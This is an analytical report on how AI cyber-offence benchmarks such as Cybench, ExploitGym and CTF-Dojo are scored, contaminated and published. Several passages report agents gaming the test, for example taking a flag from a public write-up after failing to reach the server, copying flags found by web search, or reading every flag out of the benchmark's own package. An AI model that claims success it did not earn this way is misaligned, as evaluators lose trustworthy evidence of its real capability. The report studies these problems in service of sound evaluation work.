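Language models assign most of the labels in CTF-Abacus, and one of the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8, was also a solver. The other judge, GPT 5.6 Sol, comes from a different company, which offers some protection against favouritism. Security researchers also re-judged 92 attempts without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. Errors of that size would change the overall shares by a few percentage points, but some flags would still be unsupported.

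The line between an exploit and a shortcut is sometimes unclear. Listing the readable text inside a program is a normal first step in reverse engineering, and on an easy challenge it may be the only step the organisers intended. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell the two apart on trivial challenges.

A program that searched for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag was tested as a quicker alternative to reading the whole log. It raised an alarm on 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. To know whether a flag was earned, an evaluator has to examine the steps that led up to it.

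Counting only flags with an executed attack behind them lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed how the models ranked. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.88 on Cybench alone and −0.06 on the Hack The Box set. With only six models, a few changed verdicts can reorder the list, so the exact correlations matter less than the general warning that a leaderboard's order can depend on which flags are counted.

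Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags of the four benchmarks, at 31.0%. One example is Robust CBC, the task with a first solve time of 24 hours and 54 minutes. All six models captured its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was directly exposed. No model had solved this task in 2024. The flag may have been exposed only in the version that Milner and colleagues ran, or the earlier agents may have missed it.

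Cybench's public leaderboard ranks models partly by the hardest task they have solved, so in a setup with this fault, a model could get the top result on that measure by reading a string.

An agent can also get credit without ever reaching the target. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the server in a Cybench task called Back to the Past. It went to the organisers' public code repository instead and found a write-up that included the flag. An ordinary checker would record this as a solved web challenge.

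### Why 36% and 100% can both be right

In the CTF-Abacus study, the median model recovered the flag on 36% of its Cybench attempts. If about 62% of those flags were genuine, it demonstrated an exploit on roughly 22% of attempts. Anthropic had published its 100% result earlier the same year. The two figures come from very different tests, as did the earlier results.

| Test | Models | Setup | Cybench score |
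|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | 40 tasks, 15 turns | 17.5% |
| US and UK institutes, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 100 turns | 26.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 tasks, 10 trials each | 100% |
| Milner and colleagues, 2026 | Median of six models | $3 per attempt | 36% |

The choice of models explains some of the gap. The six did not include Mythos Preview, and a median is a poor measure of how the best of them performed. But the choice of models probably does not explain the whole gap, because the six included Claude Opus 4.8, and the earlier Opus 4.6 had already reached 100% in Anthropic's test.

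Budget is another likely cause. Milner and colleagues stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure once it had cost $3. At $5 per million input tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), $3 buys at most 600,000 tokens, and fewer once the model writes anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its own CTF tasks, while the 2024 Cybench runs could use about 120,000 at most. A dollar cap also gives an expensive model fewer tokens than a cheap one, so the results reflect value for money as much as ability.

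The scaffolds differed too. Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER with its default settings, in which a planner hands parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic used its own setup, with a tool that let the model reason between commands. Technical faults also affected the two scores differently. Anthropic left out five tasks it could not run properly and repaired its grading. Milner and colleagues set aside 47 attempts they could not evaluate, but at least one attempt with an unreachable server, the Back to the Past case, stayed in the data.

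Even the list of tasks varies. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that AISI maintains, includes only 39 Cybench tasks. In March 2026 it dropped MOTP, the example in the original paper, because of a problem with the task's software licence.

Testing only cheaper models can also make AI agents in general look weaker than they are. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges that run on full virtual machines, excluding any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. It gave partial credit for checkpoints taken from public write-ups, much as Cybench does with subtasks. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the paper concluded that current agents "remain limited". This is a fair description of what models within those price limits could do, but much weaker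 evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

The higher score is usually more relevant for estimating danger, because a well-funded attacker would not stop at $3. The lower score is more useful for judging what a casual user could do with a standard tool, as long as someone has checked the flags.

### Tasks with published solutions

A score is contaminated if it is higher because the test's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data, or because the agent looked them up during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) uses "contamination" only for memorised solutions and calls lookups "cheating".

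One test measured lookups by giving D-CIPHER web search and running it on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag, and read off the one it needed.

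Lee and colleagues do not propose banning web search, because human competitors use it all the time to read about techniques. But the same search can also find the answer. Some sandboxes can restrict which websites the agent reaches. Inspect Evals offers one version of Cybench with this kind of filter and another with unrestricted network access, so two Cybench scores from the same software may not be equally protected against the agent looking up answers.

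Memorised solutions are harder to detect. Lee and colleagues compared success rates on NYU CTF Bench with those in five live competitions from 2025, whose challenges had no published solutions yet. They used two agents with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of 2026. The success rate was 14.4% on the benchmark and 6.3% in the live competitions.

The live challenges may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the old challenges alone, in which they told the agent to rely on its own reasoning and not use any prior knowledge of the challenge. Across two models, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, or from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop could be partly chance, and the instruction might also have discouraged the agents from using legitimate knowledge.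 Together, the two experiments make some effect of memory likely, but they don't establish its size.

CTF-Abacus found few memorised flags, but it could not have detected memorised methods. A model that read a write-up of a Cybench task during training may remember which weakness to look for, attack the server with real commands and receive the flag. CTF-Abacus would count this as a genuine solve, and in a sense it is one, since the model did break in. But the model skipped the search for the weakness, which is often the hardest part. All the Cybench tasks date from 2024 or earlier, so models released in 2026 have probably seen many of the write-ups. Their scores may therefore be better evidence that they can carry out an attack than that they can discover one.

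Live competitions avoid this, and a system called CTFusion lets agents enter them without disturbing the other teams. It registers all the agents as a single team and submits only the first correct flag for each challenge. It also keeps a separate record for each agent, so one agent's success reveals nothing to the others. However, each competition happens only once, so a model released a year later faces different challenges, and its score is not directly comparable with those of earlier models. Cybench's fixed tasks allow that comparison, but their solutions are public.

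## Do quiz scores predict success on executable tasks?

A knowledge quiz is much cheaper to run than a set of CTF tasks. If quiz scores predicted task scores, evaluators could give every model the quiz and run the CTF tasks only on those that did well. The published evidence gives some support to using a quiz to tell weak models from strong ones, but very little to using one to rank the strong ones.

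### The same question with and without options

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a benchmark called CTFKnow. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,084 write-ups of past challenges. They had GPT-4 extract up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each write-up and turn each piece into a question with four options. They then made a second version of each question by removing the options and changing "which of the below" to "what". A model from another company, DeepSeek, filtered out items that did not match the write-ups, leaving 1,996 pairs of questions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 323 and found slight errors in two of them.

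GPT-4-Turbo judged each answer to the open version against a reference answer, accepting it only if it would achieve the same effect without any changes.

| Test-taker | With options | Without options | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83% | 50.70% | 37 |
| Llama-3-70b | 86.52% | 36.82% | 50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.87% | 51.90% | 34 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.21% | 35.37% | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.16% | 30.36% | 49 |
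| Five student CTF players | 63.33% | 32.66% | 31 |

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall. After correction for chance, GPT-4o's score with options is still about 84%.

Llama-3-70b and GPT-4-Turbo nearly tied when given answer options; Llama answered 13 more questions correctly. Without options, GPT-4-Turbo answered 301 more correctly. The multiple-choice scores alone gave no reason to expect this gap.

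The result depends on the judge, and GPT-4-Turbo was judging its own answers. Ji and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-72B regrade those answers. Its score was about three points higher, at 55.26%, so GPT-4-Turbo does not seem to have inflated its own score. But Qwen did not regrade Llama's answers, so GPT-4-Turbo may still have graded Llama too strictly. That bias would have to be much larger than three points to produce the 15-point gap.

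The fall itself is harder to interpret. Without four options to choose from, a question like "What command would work?" may have dozens of right answers, but the judge has only one for reference, so a model that proposed a different valid method could lose the point. The students' scores also fell by about 31 points, although human markers graded their answers. People, too, find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise one, so the fall alone does not show a special weakness in language models.

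Accuracy on the open questions does seem to track the difficulty of the original challenges. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the questions based on challenges that were among the easiest in their competition, and about 45% of those based on challenges among the hardest.

### From answers to flags

A model can answer even an open question without running anything. Ji and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 executable tasks from Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF competition. The model solved 39 tasks in a basic scaffold and 73 in CTFAgent, the researchers' own scaffold, which has better tools and looks up relevant passages in a library of CTF knowledge. On the 200 harder tasks of NYU CTF Bench, GPT-4-Turbo with CTFAgent solved 18, or 9%.

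GPT-4-Turbo had one quiz score throughout. No formula that starts from that score alone could predict 39%, 73% and 9%.

Other studies also find that the scaffold, which a quiz doesn't test, has a large effect. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), which tested 14 models on 15 executable tasks, found that GPT-4o's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in one text format (XML) instead of another (JSON). *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that, in every benchmark it reviewed, adding an agent scaffold to a model made a bigger difference than moving to the next generation of models.

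*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) appears to overstate the gap between GPT-4o's cybersecurity knowledge and its ability to solve CTF tasks. Its chart shows GPT-4o scoring 87.83% on CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions but solving only 19.5% of CTF tasks, or 36.5% with retrieved knowledge. The accompanying text says that GPT-4o solved 39 InterCode-CTF tasks without retrieved knowledge and 73 with it. The survey seems to have divided these counts by 200, the number of tasks in NYU CTF Bench, because that gives exactly the percentages in the chart, but InterCode-CTF has only 100 tasks.

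The chart has two other errors. The model that solved those tasks was GPT-4-Turbo, not GPT-4o. The rise to 73 came from retrieved knowledge and better tools together, while retrieved knowledge alone brought the total to 61. The correct figures for GPT-4-Turbo are 85.87% on the quiz with answer options, 51.90% without them, and 39% or 73% of the tasks solved, depending on the scaffold.

Even the corrected comparison is only partly fair, because the questions come from write-ups of hundreds of competitions and the tasks come from only one, picoCTF. Scores also depend on how hard the items are, so the difference between a quiz score and a task score does not mean much on its own. With the better scaffold, GPT-4-Turbo got a larger share of the tasks right than of the open questions. But the picoCTF tasks were easier than many of the challenges behind the questions, so this result is little evidence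 that breaking into a system is easier than describing how to do it.

### Why agents fail at tasks they seem to understand

Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier InterCode-CTF attempts to find out what had gone wrong. Many agents wrote a solution script but could not install a software library it needed. Others had everything installed but failed to debug errors in the script. In one cryptography task, the agent correctly saw that it had to factor a large number. It could have looked the factors up in an online database, but it kept trying to calculate them until it ran out of time.

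These examples suggest that the model can identify the right steps but the environment prevents it from carrying them out. For each InterCode-CTF task, the researchers also counted whether GPT-4-Turbo had correctly identified the weakness, even if it never got the flag, and those counts complicate this explanation.

| Scaffold | Weakness identified | Flag captured |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48 | 39 |
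| With retrieved knowledge | 69 | 61 |
| With better tools | 76 | 59 |
| With both | 82 | 73 |

With the basic scaffold, the model found the weakness but failed to exploit it in only nine tasks. In the other 52 unsolved tasks, it never found the weakness. But with better tools and no new security knowledge, the number of weaknesses it identified rose from 48 to 76. An agent that can't open a file, or can't convert a program back into readable code, can't recognise the flaw inside. A quiz question avoids this problem by giving the model the relevant facts.

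Retrieved knowledge also helped, although GPT-4-Turbo had already done well on the quiz. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model having most of the knowledge but failing to recall the right piece in a particular situation. The results on the open questions are consistent with this explanation. Some of the retrieved passages may also have been close to a solution, since they came from write-ups.

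Agents also made poor use of feedback. CTFAgent had 30 rounds per task and failed most often by running out of them. After its first idea failed, it often stopped working on the task and produced irrelevant text, such as remarks on the importance of CTF competitions. On NYU CTF Bench, it gave up on 67 tasks.

The ability to recover from mistakes can greatly affect an agent's success on tasks with several steps. Suppose a task takes six steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If any mistake ends the attempt, the agent finishes 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of its attempts. A second agent has the same 90% chance at each step but can notice a mistake and retry that step once, with the same chance of success. It completes each step 99% of the time and finishes about 94% of its attempts. Both agents know the same amount about each step, so they would get the same score on a quiz made of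 six separate questions.

PentestEval, a benchmark described by He et al., splits a penetration test into six stages and scores each one separately. The systems tested averaged 0.41 per stage, but fully autonomous agents succeeded in fewer than 6% of complete penetration tests.

### Four models with both kinds of score

The models in the CTFKnow study are now old, but *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on quizzes, CTF tasks and other exercises. Its summary reports about 70% success on knowledge tests but 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence contests, 20-minute matches between two teams of agents with identical vulnerable servers.

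The two percentages aren't comparable, because the 70% is a share of questions answered correctly and the 20% to 40% is a share of machines on which a model beat its opponent. For example, alias1 played GPT-5 on ten machines, winning on two, losing on four and tying on four. Two evenly matched models, however skilled, would each win half the time, or less if they sometimes tied. Win rates between 20% and 40% are therefore what one would expect from roughly equal opponents, and they don't measure how much harder it is to execute a task than to answer quiz questions.

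The same paper allows a more useful comparison because it has scores for four of its models on both Cybench and four knowledge tests: SecEval, CyberMetric and two parts of CTIBench, which covers information about attackers and their methods.

| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Average of the four knowledge tests | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 73% | 28% |
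| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 79% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 72% | 10% |

All four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but the best solved three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. alias0 had the highest average on the knowledge tests, but its successor, alias1, did more than twice as well on Cybench.

The rank correlation with Cybench is 0 for SecEval and 0.4 for the average of the four tests. Neither number means much, because with only four models the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The study did not run the knowledge tests on the best model on Cybench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (46%), and those tests did not include WMDP-Cyber. Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, also makes alias0 and alias1, so it has an interest in results that show progress from one to the other.

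### A precise score and a relevant one

The small number of tasks is as much of a problem as the small number of models. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 45% on the 1,987 questions of WMDP-Cyber has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The margin is about 12 points for a score of 17.5% on the 40 tasks of Cybench, which gives a range of 6% to 29%. The formula is rough for so few items, and a better one gives 9% to 32%. These calculations all treat the items as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones.

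Cybench would need about 1,150 tasks to match the quiz's margin of error at that score. Running the same 40 tasks many times averages out luck in individual attempts but does not make the tasks more representative.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave models ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench tasks. Llama 4 Maverick solved seven tasks and Qwen3-Coder solved ten. Qwen3-Coder's total is over 40% higher, but the report reasonably describes the tested models' performance as "relatively similar". The difference is 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points if the two results are independent. The real margin is probably somewhat smaller because both models faced the same tasks, but a difference of three tasks is still very little evidence. The difference between alias0 and alias1 on Cybench, about six tasks out of 35, could also be due to chance.

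The quiz is therefore more precise than the executable tasks, but it measures a less relevant ability. Llama-3-70b and GPT-4-Turbo did equally well on CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. That result did not help predict how well they would answer without a list of options, and was even less useful for predicting how well they would attack a server.

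### Why the correlation depends on which models are compared

When models differ greatly in strength, both kinds of score rise with general ability. Ji and colleagues note that models that did better on general benchmarks such as MMLU also did better on CTFKnow. On executable tasks, 3CB found that larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 scored 63.90 on *DefenderBench* (2025), which combines several cybersecurity tasks into one score, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 58.90 and the smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 47.50. In the benchmark's simulated network intrusions, the very small Llama 3.2 1B succeeded 8.33% of the time and generally failed to take over even one additional machine.

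A study of models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5 would almost certainly find a high correlation between quiz and task scores, mostly because more capable models do better on both. A study of only the five best models could find no correlation without contradicting that result.

The CTFKnow scores illustrate this, although both versions of the test are quizzes. Across all five models, the correlation between scores with and without answer options is 0.77. Among the top three on the multiple-choice version, it is 0.12. Five models are too few to give either figure much weight, but the pattern is familiar in statistics. A test that separates a mixed group well can be nearly useless within a group of similar ability.

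No published correlation between WMDP-Cyber scores and CTF results has been found, although a company that ran both tests on its own models could calculate one in an afternoon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in the outcome, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A study would need about 16 models for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It would also have to test all the models in comparable scaffolds, report the correlation separately for the strong models, and check the logs, because models capture some flags by cheating. On five of the 23 Cybench tasks in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), every success under the ordinary instructions came from cheating.

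Such a study may become harder because some developers no longer use quizzes to measure cyber capability. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* tests it with the CyberGym and HackerBench benchmarks, and puts the WMDP questions in its chapter on biology and chemistry.

The gap between quiz and task scores has shrunk or reversed on some sets of tasks. According to He and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76% of a 50-task set called CTFTiny, and a system called STRIATUM-CTF finished first among 22 teams in a live university competition. The perfect Cybench scores that Anthropic reported in 2026 are higher than any quiz score in the CTFKnow or CAIBench studies. Agents have clearly become much better at the tasks, but nobody has published quiz scores alongside these results, so they don't show that a quiz predicts which agents are better. A quiz also can't predict differences between agents on a set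 of tasks that they all solve.

### Using a quiz as a screening test

A screening test needs to avoid clearing models that could do the dangerous tasks, but it doesn't need to rank the models that pass it. Li and colleagues proposed something like this use for WMDP, since they treat a low score as more informative than a high one. The results for very small models are consistent with this use. No study here found a model that did badly on a knowledge test and well on executable tasks, though hardly any looked for one.

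Current quizzes are also too easy to screen out many models. With any CyberMetric pass mark below 87%, all four CAIBench models would go on to further testing, including Qwen3-32B, which solved only 10% of Cybench. On CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions, even the weakest of five models outscored the student CTF players by 16 points. CTFKnow's open-ended questions would make a better screen because the same models' scores span 22 points instead of nine, although the answers need a judge to grade them.

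A model that fails the screening quiz may also become dangerous later. Ji and colleagues' scaffold left GPT-4-Turbo's quiz score unchanged but nearly doubled the number of InterCode-CTF tasks it solved. Further training can also improve task performance. He and colleagues describe a project that trained Qwen3-32B on simulated hacking sessions based on 6,188 write-ups, which raised its success rate on three CTF benchmarks by 13.1 percentage points. The original model already scores 88% on one quiz, so that quiz has little room to show the improvement.

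How much a quiz screen saves depends on who uses it. At the limit of $3 per attempt that Milner and colleagues set, one run through all 40 Cybench tasks costs at most $120, and someone also has to set up the sandbox. A company about to release a major new model has little reason to economise on that, and its model would pass the quiz anyway. Someone sorting through thousands of openly available models would save far more. Many of those models are small, and a low quiz score is most likely to reflect a real lack of ability when the model is small.

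## Why can realistic attack tasks be published in cybersecurity?

Anyone can download the 40 Cybench tasks, along with the vulnerable servers and a working agent to attack them. Researchers give several reasons for thinking this is acceptable, but some show only that a task is safe to run, not that it is safe to publish.

### A target that nobody depends on

Organisers build CTF challenges to be broken into, which is part of Ji and colleagues' defence of their agent, CTFAgent. Challenge servers are isolated from systems that real users depend on, and the agent stops once it has the flag. The challenge files also contain no information about anyone's network.

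This argument applies to the exercise itself but not to the skill needed to solve it. Nobody relies on the faulty login page in MOTP, but other websites may contain the same kind of programming mistake. Ji and colleagues accept that someone could misuse their agent to attack web applications without permission. The more closely a challenge resembles real work, the better it serves as a proxy, but the less reason this argument gives to think that publishing it is safe.

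### Material that was already public

A benchmark built from published CTF challenges and solutions reveals no secrets. Players routinely publish their solutions, and Ji and colleagues gathered more than 10,000 write-ups from five years of competitions before filtering them for quality. Arizona State University runs pwn.college, a public archive of old challenges with users in 145 countries.

Publishing does less harm if attackers would have the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this consideration "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. But they don't accept that researchers can justify publishing on the grounds that somebody else would publish the same knowledge, or that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. If every researcher reasons this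 way, the whole field publishes and nobody weighs the total effect. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

Even when every challenge in a benchmark is old and public, the benchmark also adds something, because it puts the challenges in a form that a machine can attempt thousands of times. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* that getting one archived challenge to run can take an expert up to an hour. Their automated pipeline takes half a second on average, and 650 of its 658 challenges passed every check in repeated runs.

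### Patches and the habit of disclosure

People in computer security have long published attack techniques and then built defences against them. In 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published "Smashing the stack for fun and profit", an article on a way to take control of a running program. Two years later, researchers presented StackGuard, which detects that kind of attack by placing a secret value in memory and checking whether anything has overwritten it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from flaws in real software, still includes this protection among the standard defences it tests.

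Researchers who find a flaw in a particular product often use staged release, also called responsible disclosure. They tell the software's maker first and the public later, to give the maker time to write a patch. The standard waiting period is now 90 days. Supporters of disclosure argue that "security through obscurity" does not work, because attackers will find the flaw whether or not anyone announces it.

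Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure often favours the defender in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them.

Publishing attack methods can work badly in other fields. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Pathogens can be even harder to defend against, since some have no vaccine.

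However, the patch argument does not apply well to CTF tasks. A challenge server has no users to protect, so publishing its flaw does not lead to a useful patch. Defenders still benefit because people who practise on the challenge learn to recognise the mistake elsewhere, but this benefit is slower and less certain than that of an automatic update.

The argument for disclosure applies even less well to an agent, because patching the flaws it finds doesn't remove its ability to find more. Shevlane and Dafoe raised a similar concern after OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. Both sides of that debate borrowed arguments from vulnerability disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the conclusions carried over to AI research, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Hacking agents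 attack software, which is easier to repair, so the case for publishing them is probably stronger than for the systems Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind, but weaker than the case for disclosing a single bug.

### Automatic checking and the Metasploit precedent

Automatic flag checking is a good reason to use executable tasks, but it is not evidence that they are safe. It also makes them easier to use for training, as CTF-Dojo shows.

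Security professionals also have a tradition of sharing offensive tools. Zhang and colleagues compare the Cybench agent to Metasploit and OWASP Nettacker, two open-source penetration-testing tools. Criminals can download these tools too, but the profession broadly accepts that the benefits outweigh that risk. Zhang and colleagues also cite Rad (2015), who argues that restrictions mainly hurt people who obey the law, because attackers can buy equivalent tools on black markets.

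The precedent is informative, but it depends on how much skill a tool requires. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Ready-made attack code enlarges this group, and an agent that chooses its own tools, reads the error messages and tries again could enlarge it further.

### Cybench's ethics statement after 2024

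Zhang and colleagues defend the release of Cybench in an ethics statement. They acknowledge that criminals might use the agent against real systems, but say the risk is limited because "current agents are not able to complete difficult cybersecurity tasks". They also argue that the agent resembles existing penetration-testing tools, and that releasing it adds little risk because others have already released similar agents. Their other two reasons are that governments need evidence about what these systems can do and that other scientists need the code and data to reproduce the results.

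The premise about current agents was reasonable in 2024, when models solved only some of the easiest Cybench tasks. Models have since saturated the benchmark, so the premise no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues wrote that agents might soon substantially outclass older tools, and that releasing the benchmark might hasten this. They did not say whether they would still favour release once that happened.

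The change most weakens the comparison with Metasploit. That comparison depended on the agent having a similar balance of risks and benefits to existing tools, which is harder to argue when an agent solves professional-level challenges unaided.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument about marginal risk in principle, but it looks fairly good in hindsight. The Cybench agent has a short memory and a low turn limit. The strongest results in ExploitGym came from recent models running in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the danger now comes from the model, so withdrawing the 2024 Cybench agent would protect almost nobody.

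The other two arguments do not depend on agents being weak. Governments need independent measurements more as agents improve, although a saturated benchmark provides fewer of them. Reproducibility has also proved useful. Because Milner and colleagues could run the Cybench tasks and read the logs themselves, they were able to discover that some flags were exposed.

Releasing Cybench therefore still looks justified, though on narrower grounds than the paper gave. Anyone publishing a harder benchmark today needs a different argument, because they cannot assume that agents will fail at it.

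### Where researchers hold back

Zhang and colleagues contrast their decision to publish with three 2024 papers by Fang and colleagues, who reported that agents could hack websites and exploit vulnerabilities but withheld the details. Happe and Cito released their penetration-testing code, arguing that attackers would use language models anyway and defenders had to prepare.

Ji and colleagues released their quiz, CTFKnow, to everyone, but they review each request for CTFAgent and give access only to researchers affiliated with an institution. They had some reason for caution, since CTFAgent finished in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 participants in the 2024 picoCTF competition. Treating the two differently also makes sense because the quiz contains facts that were already in public write-ups, while the agent does the work for its user.

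The review may no longer achieve much. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* describes an agent that the people who run a university society's competition programme built as an experiment. They ran it on a beginners' competition after the event had ended. It downloaded every challenge, started a separate solver for each, and solved 20 in under ten minutes. If a student society can build such an agent, withholding one from 2025 will not delay a capable attacker for long. Withholding it may still stop a few casual attackers, and requires little more than an application from legitimate researchers.

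### Benchmarks built from real flaws

The argument about harmless targets is weaker when a benchmark uses real software, because people use that software. Researchers therefore have to decide which flaws to include and how much to reveal about attacking them.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs to find errors and reports them to the developers. The developers had already fixed every flaw in the benchmark. An agent receives a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers it. The main task only requires the agent to crash the program, which is far less than taking over a system.

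ExploitGym covers the next stage, in which an agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack that retrieves a flag. The 898 tasks come from ordinary applications (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers (185). According to the ethics statement, all the data come from public sources and developers had patched every flaw before it entered the benchmark. Some of the Linux flaws came with complete public exploits. The researchers cut these down to inputs that only trigger the flaw and removed details of the attack from the descriptions.

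*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in the browser engine V8 and leaves the engine's normal defences switched on. The agent sees the patch, which helps it locate the flaw. The benchmark measures progress through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Lee and Brumley have published all the code and containers.

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Best result | Release policy |
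|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | About 20% at publication in 2025; 83% in April 2026 | Fixed flaws; new finds go to the developers |
| ExploitGym | Turn a trigger into a working attack | 157 of 898 (17.5%), May 2026 | Public sources and fixed flaws; new finds stay private until a patch or for 90 days |
| ExploitBench | Progress through 16 steps to full control | Full control on 18 of 41 (44%), May 2026 | Open code and containers; transcripts from public models |

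All three 2026 results are from Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported the CyberGym figure itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second on ExploitGym with 120 tasks. These scores are several months old, and newer models may do better.

The percentages are not directly comparable. The main ExploitGym results come from runs with standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, while ExploitBench keeps the defences on, supplies the patch and allows 300 turns. ExploitBench does show a wide gap between models. Of the eight publicly deployed models it tested, only GPT-5.5 reached full control, and it did so on a single flaw when running in OpenAI's own tool.

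Using patched flaws is a sensible rule, but a patch protects only those who install it. The CyberGym paper notes that attackers routinely study patches to work out how to attack systems that have not been updated. An old flaw in a program that updates itself is therefore safer to include than a recent one in software that people update by hand.

Testing on real software can also uncover previously unknown flaws, a hazard that a capture-the-flag exercise on a made-up server cannot produce. Wang and colleagues found 34 such flaws in the CyberGym experiments and reported all of them to the developers, who had patched ten by the time of writing. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them came through a weakness other than the one in the task. Some of these weaknesses may have been known problems in old versions, but the agent also searched the source code for new ones.

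The record of a test can therefore be more dangerous than the test itself. The published ExploitBench transcripts come from public models, so they don't include those of Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available and produced nearly all the successful attacks. Many readers would find the Mythos Preview transcripts the most interesting part of the study, but an attacker could use them to target an unpatched browser.

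The ExploitGym researchers also ran their experiments through OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that switch off safeguards for approved security research. The companies control access to the capable model, while the tasks can circulate more freely. Controlling access to the model makes sense if the model supplies most of the ability, but it does not work for models that anyone can download and train further.

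### What training changes

CTF-Dojo shows how harmless tasks can contribute to a dangerous ability. Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, packaged 658 old challenges from 50 competitions and had two openly available models attempt them, sometimes with a public write-up as a hint. Whenever an attempt captured the flag, they could save its full sequence of commands and reasoning as a training example.

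This produced 1,006 successful attempts at 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two per challenge and discarded very long ones, which left 486. They removed the text of the hints, then trained three sizes of Qwen3, another openly available model, to imitate these attempts. This method is called rejection sampling because it rejects failed attempts before training.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Cybench before | Cybench after |
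|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 5.0% | 17.5% |

The averages cover 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The largest gain was 9.9 percentage points, for the 32B model. On InterCode-CTF alone, that model's score rose 17.6 points, from 65.9% to 83.5%.

The Cybench gain is probably less dramatic than it looks. Before training, the 32B model did worse on Cybench than the smaller 14B model, which suggests an unusually low starting point. Cybench also has only 40 tasks, so a rise from 5.0% to 17.5% means about five more solved tasks. The average is better evidence because it covers more tasks and rose for all three model sizes. Scores also rose almost steadily as the researchers added examples, so using more than 486 would probably raise them further.

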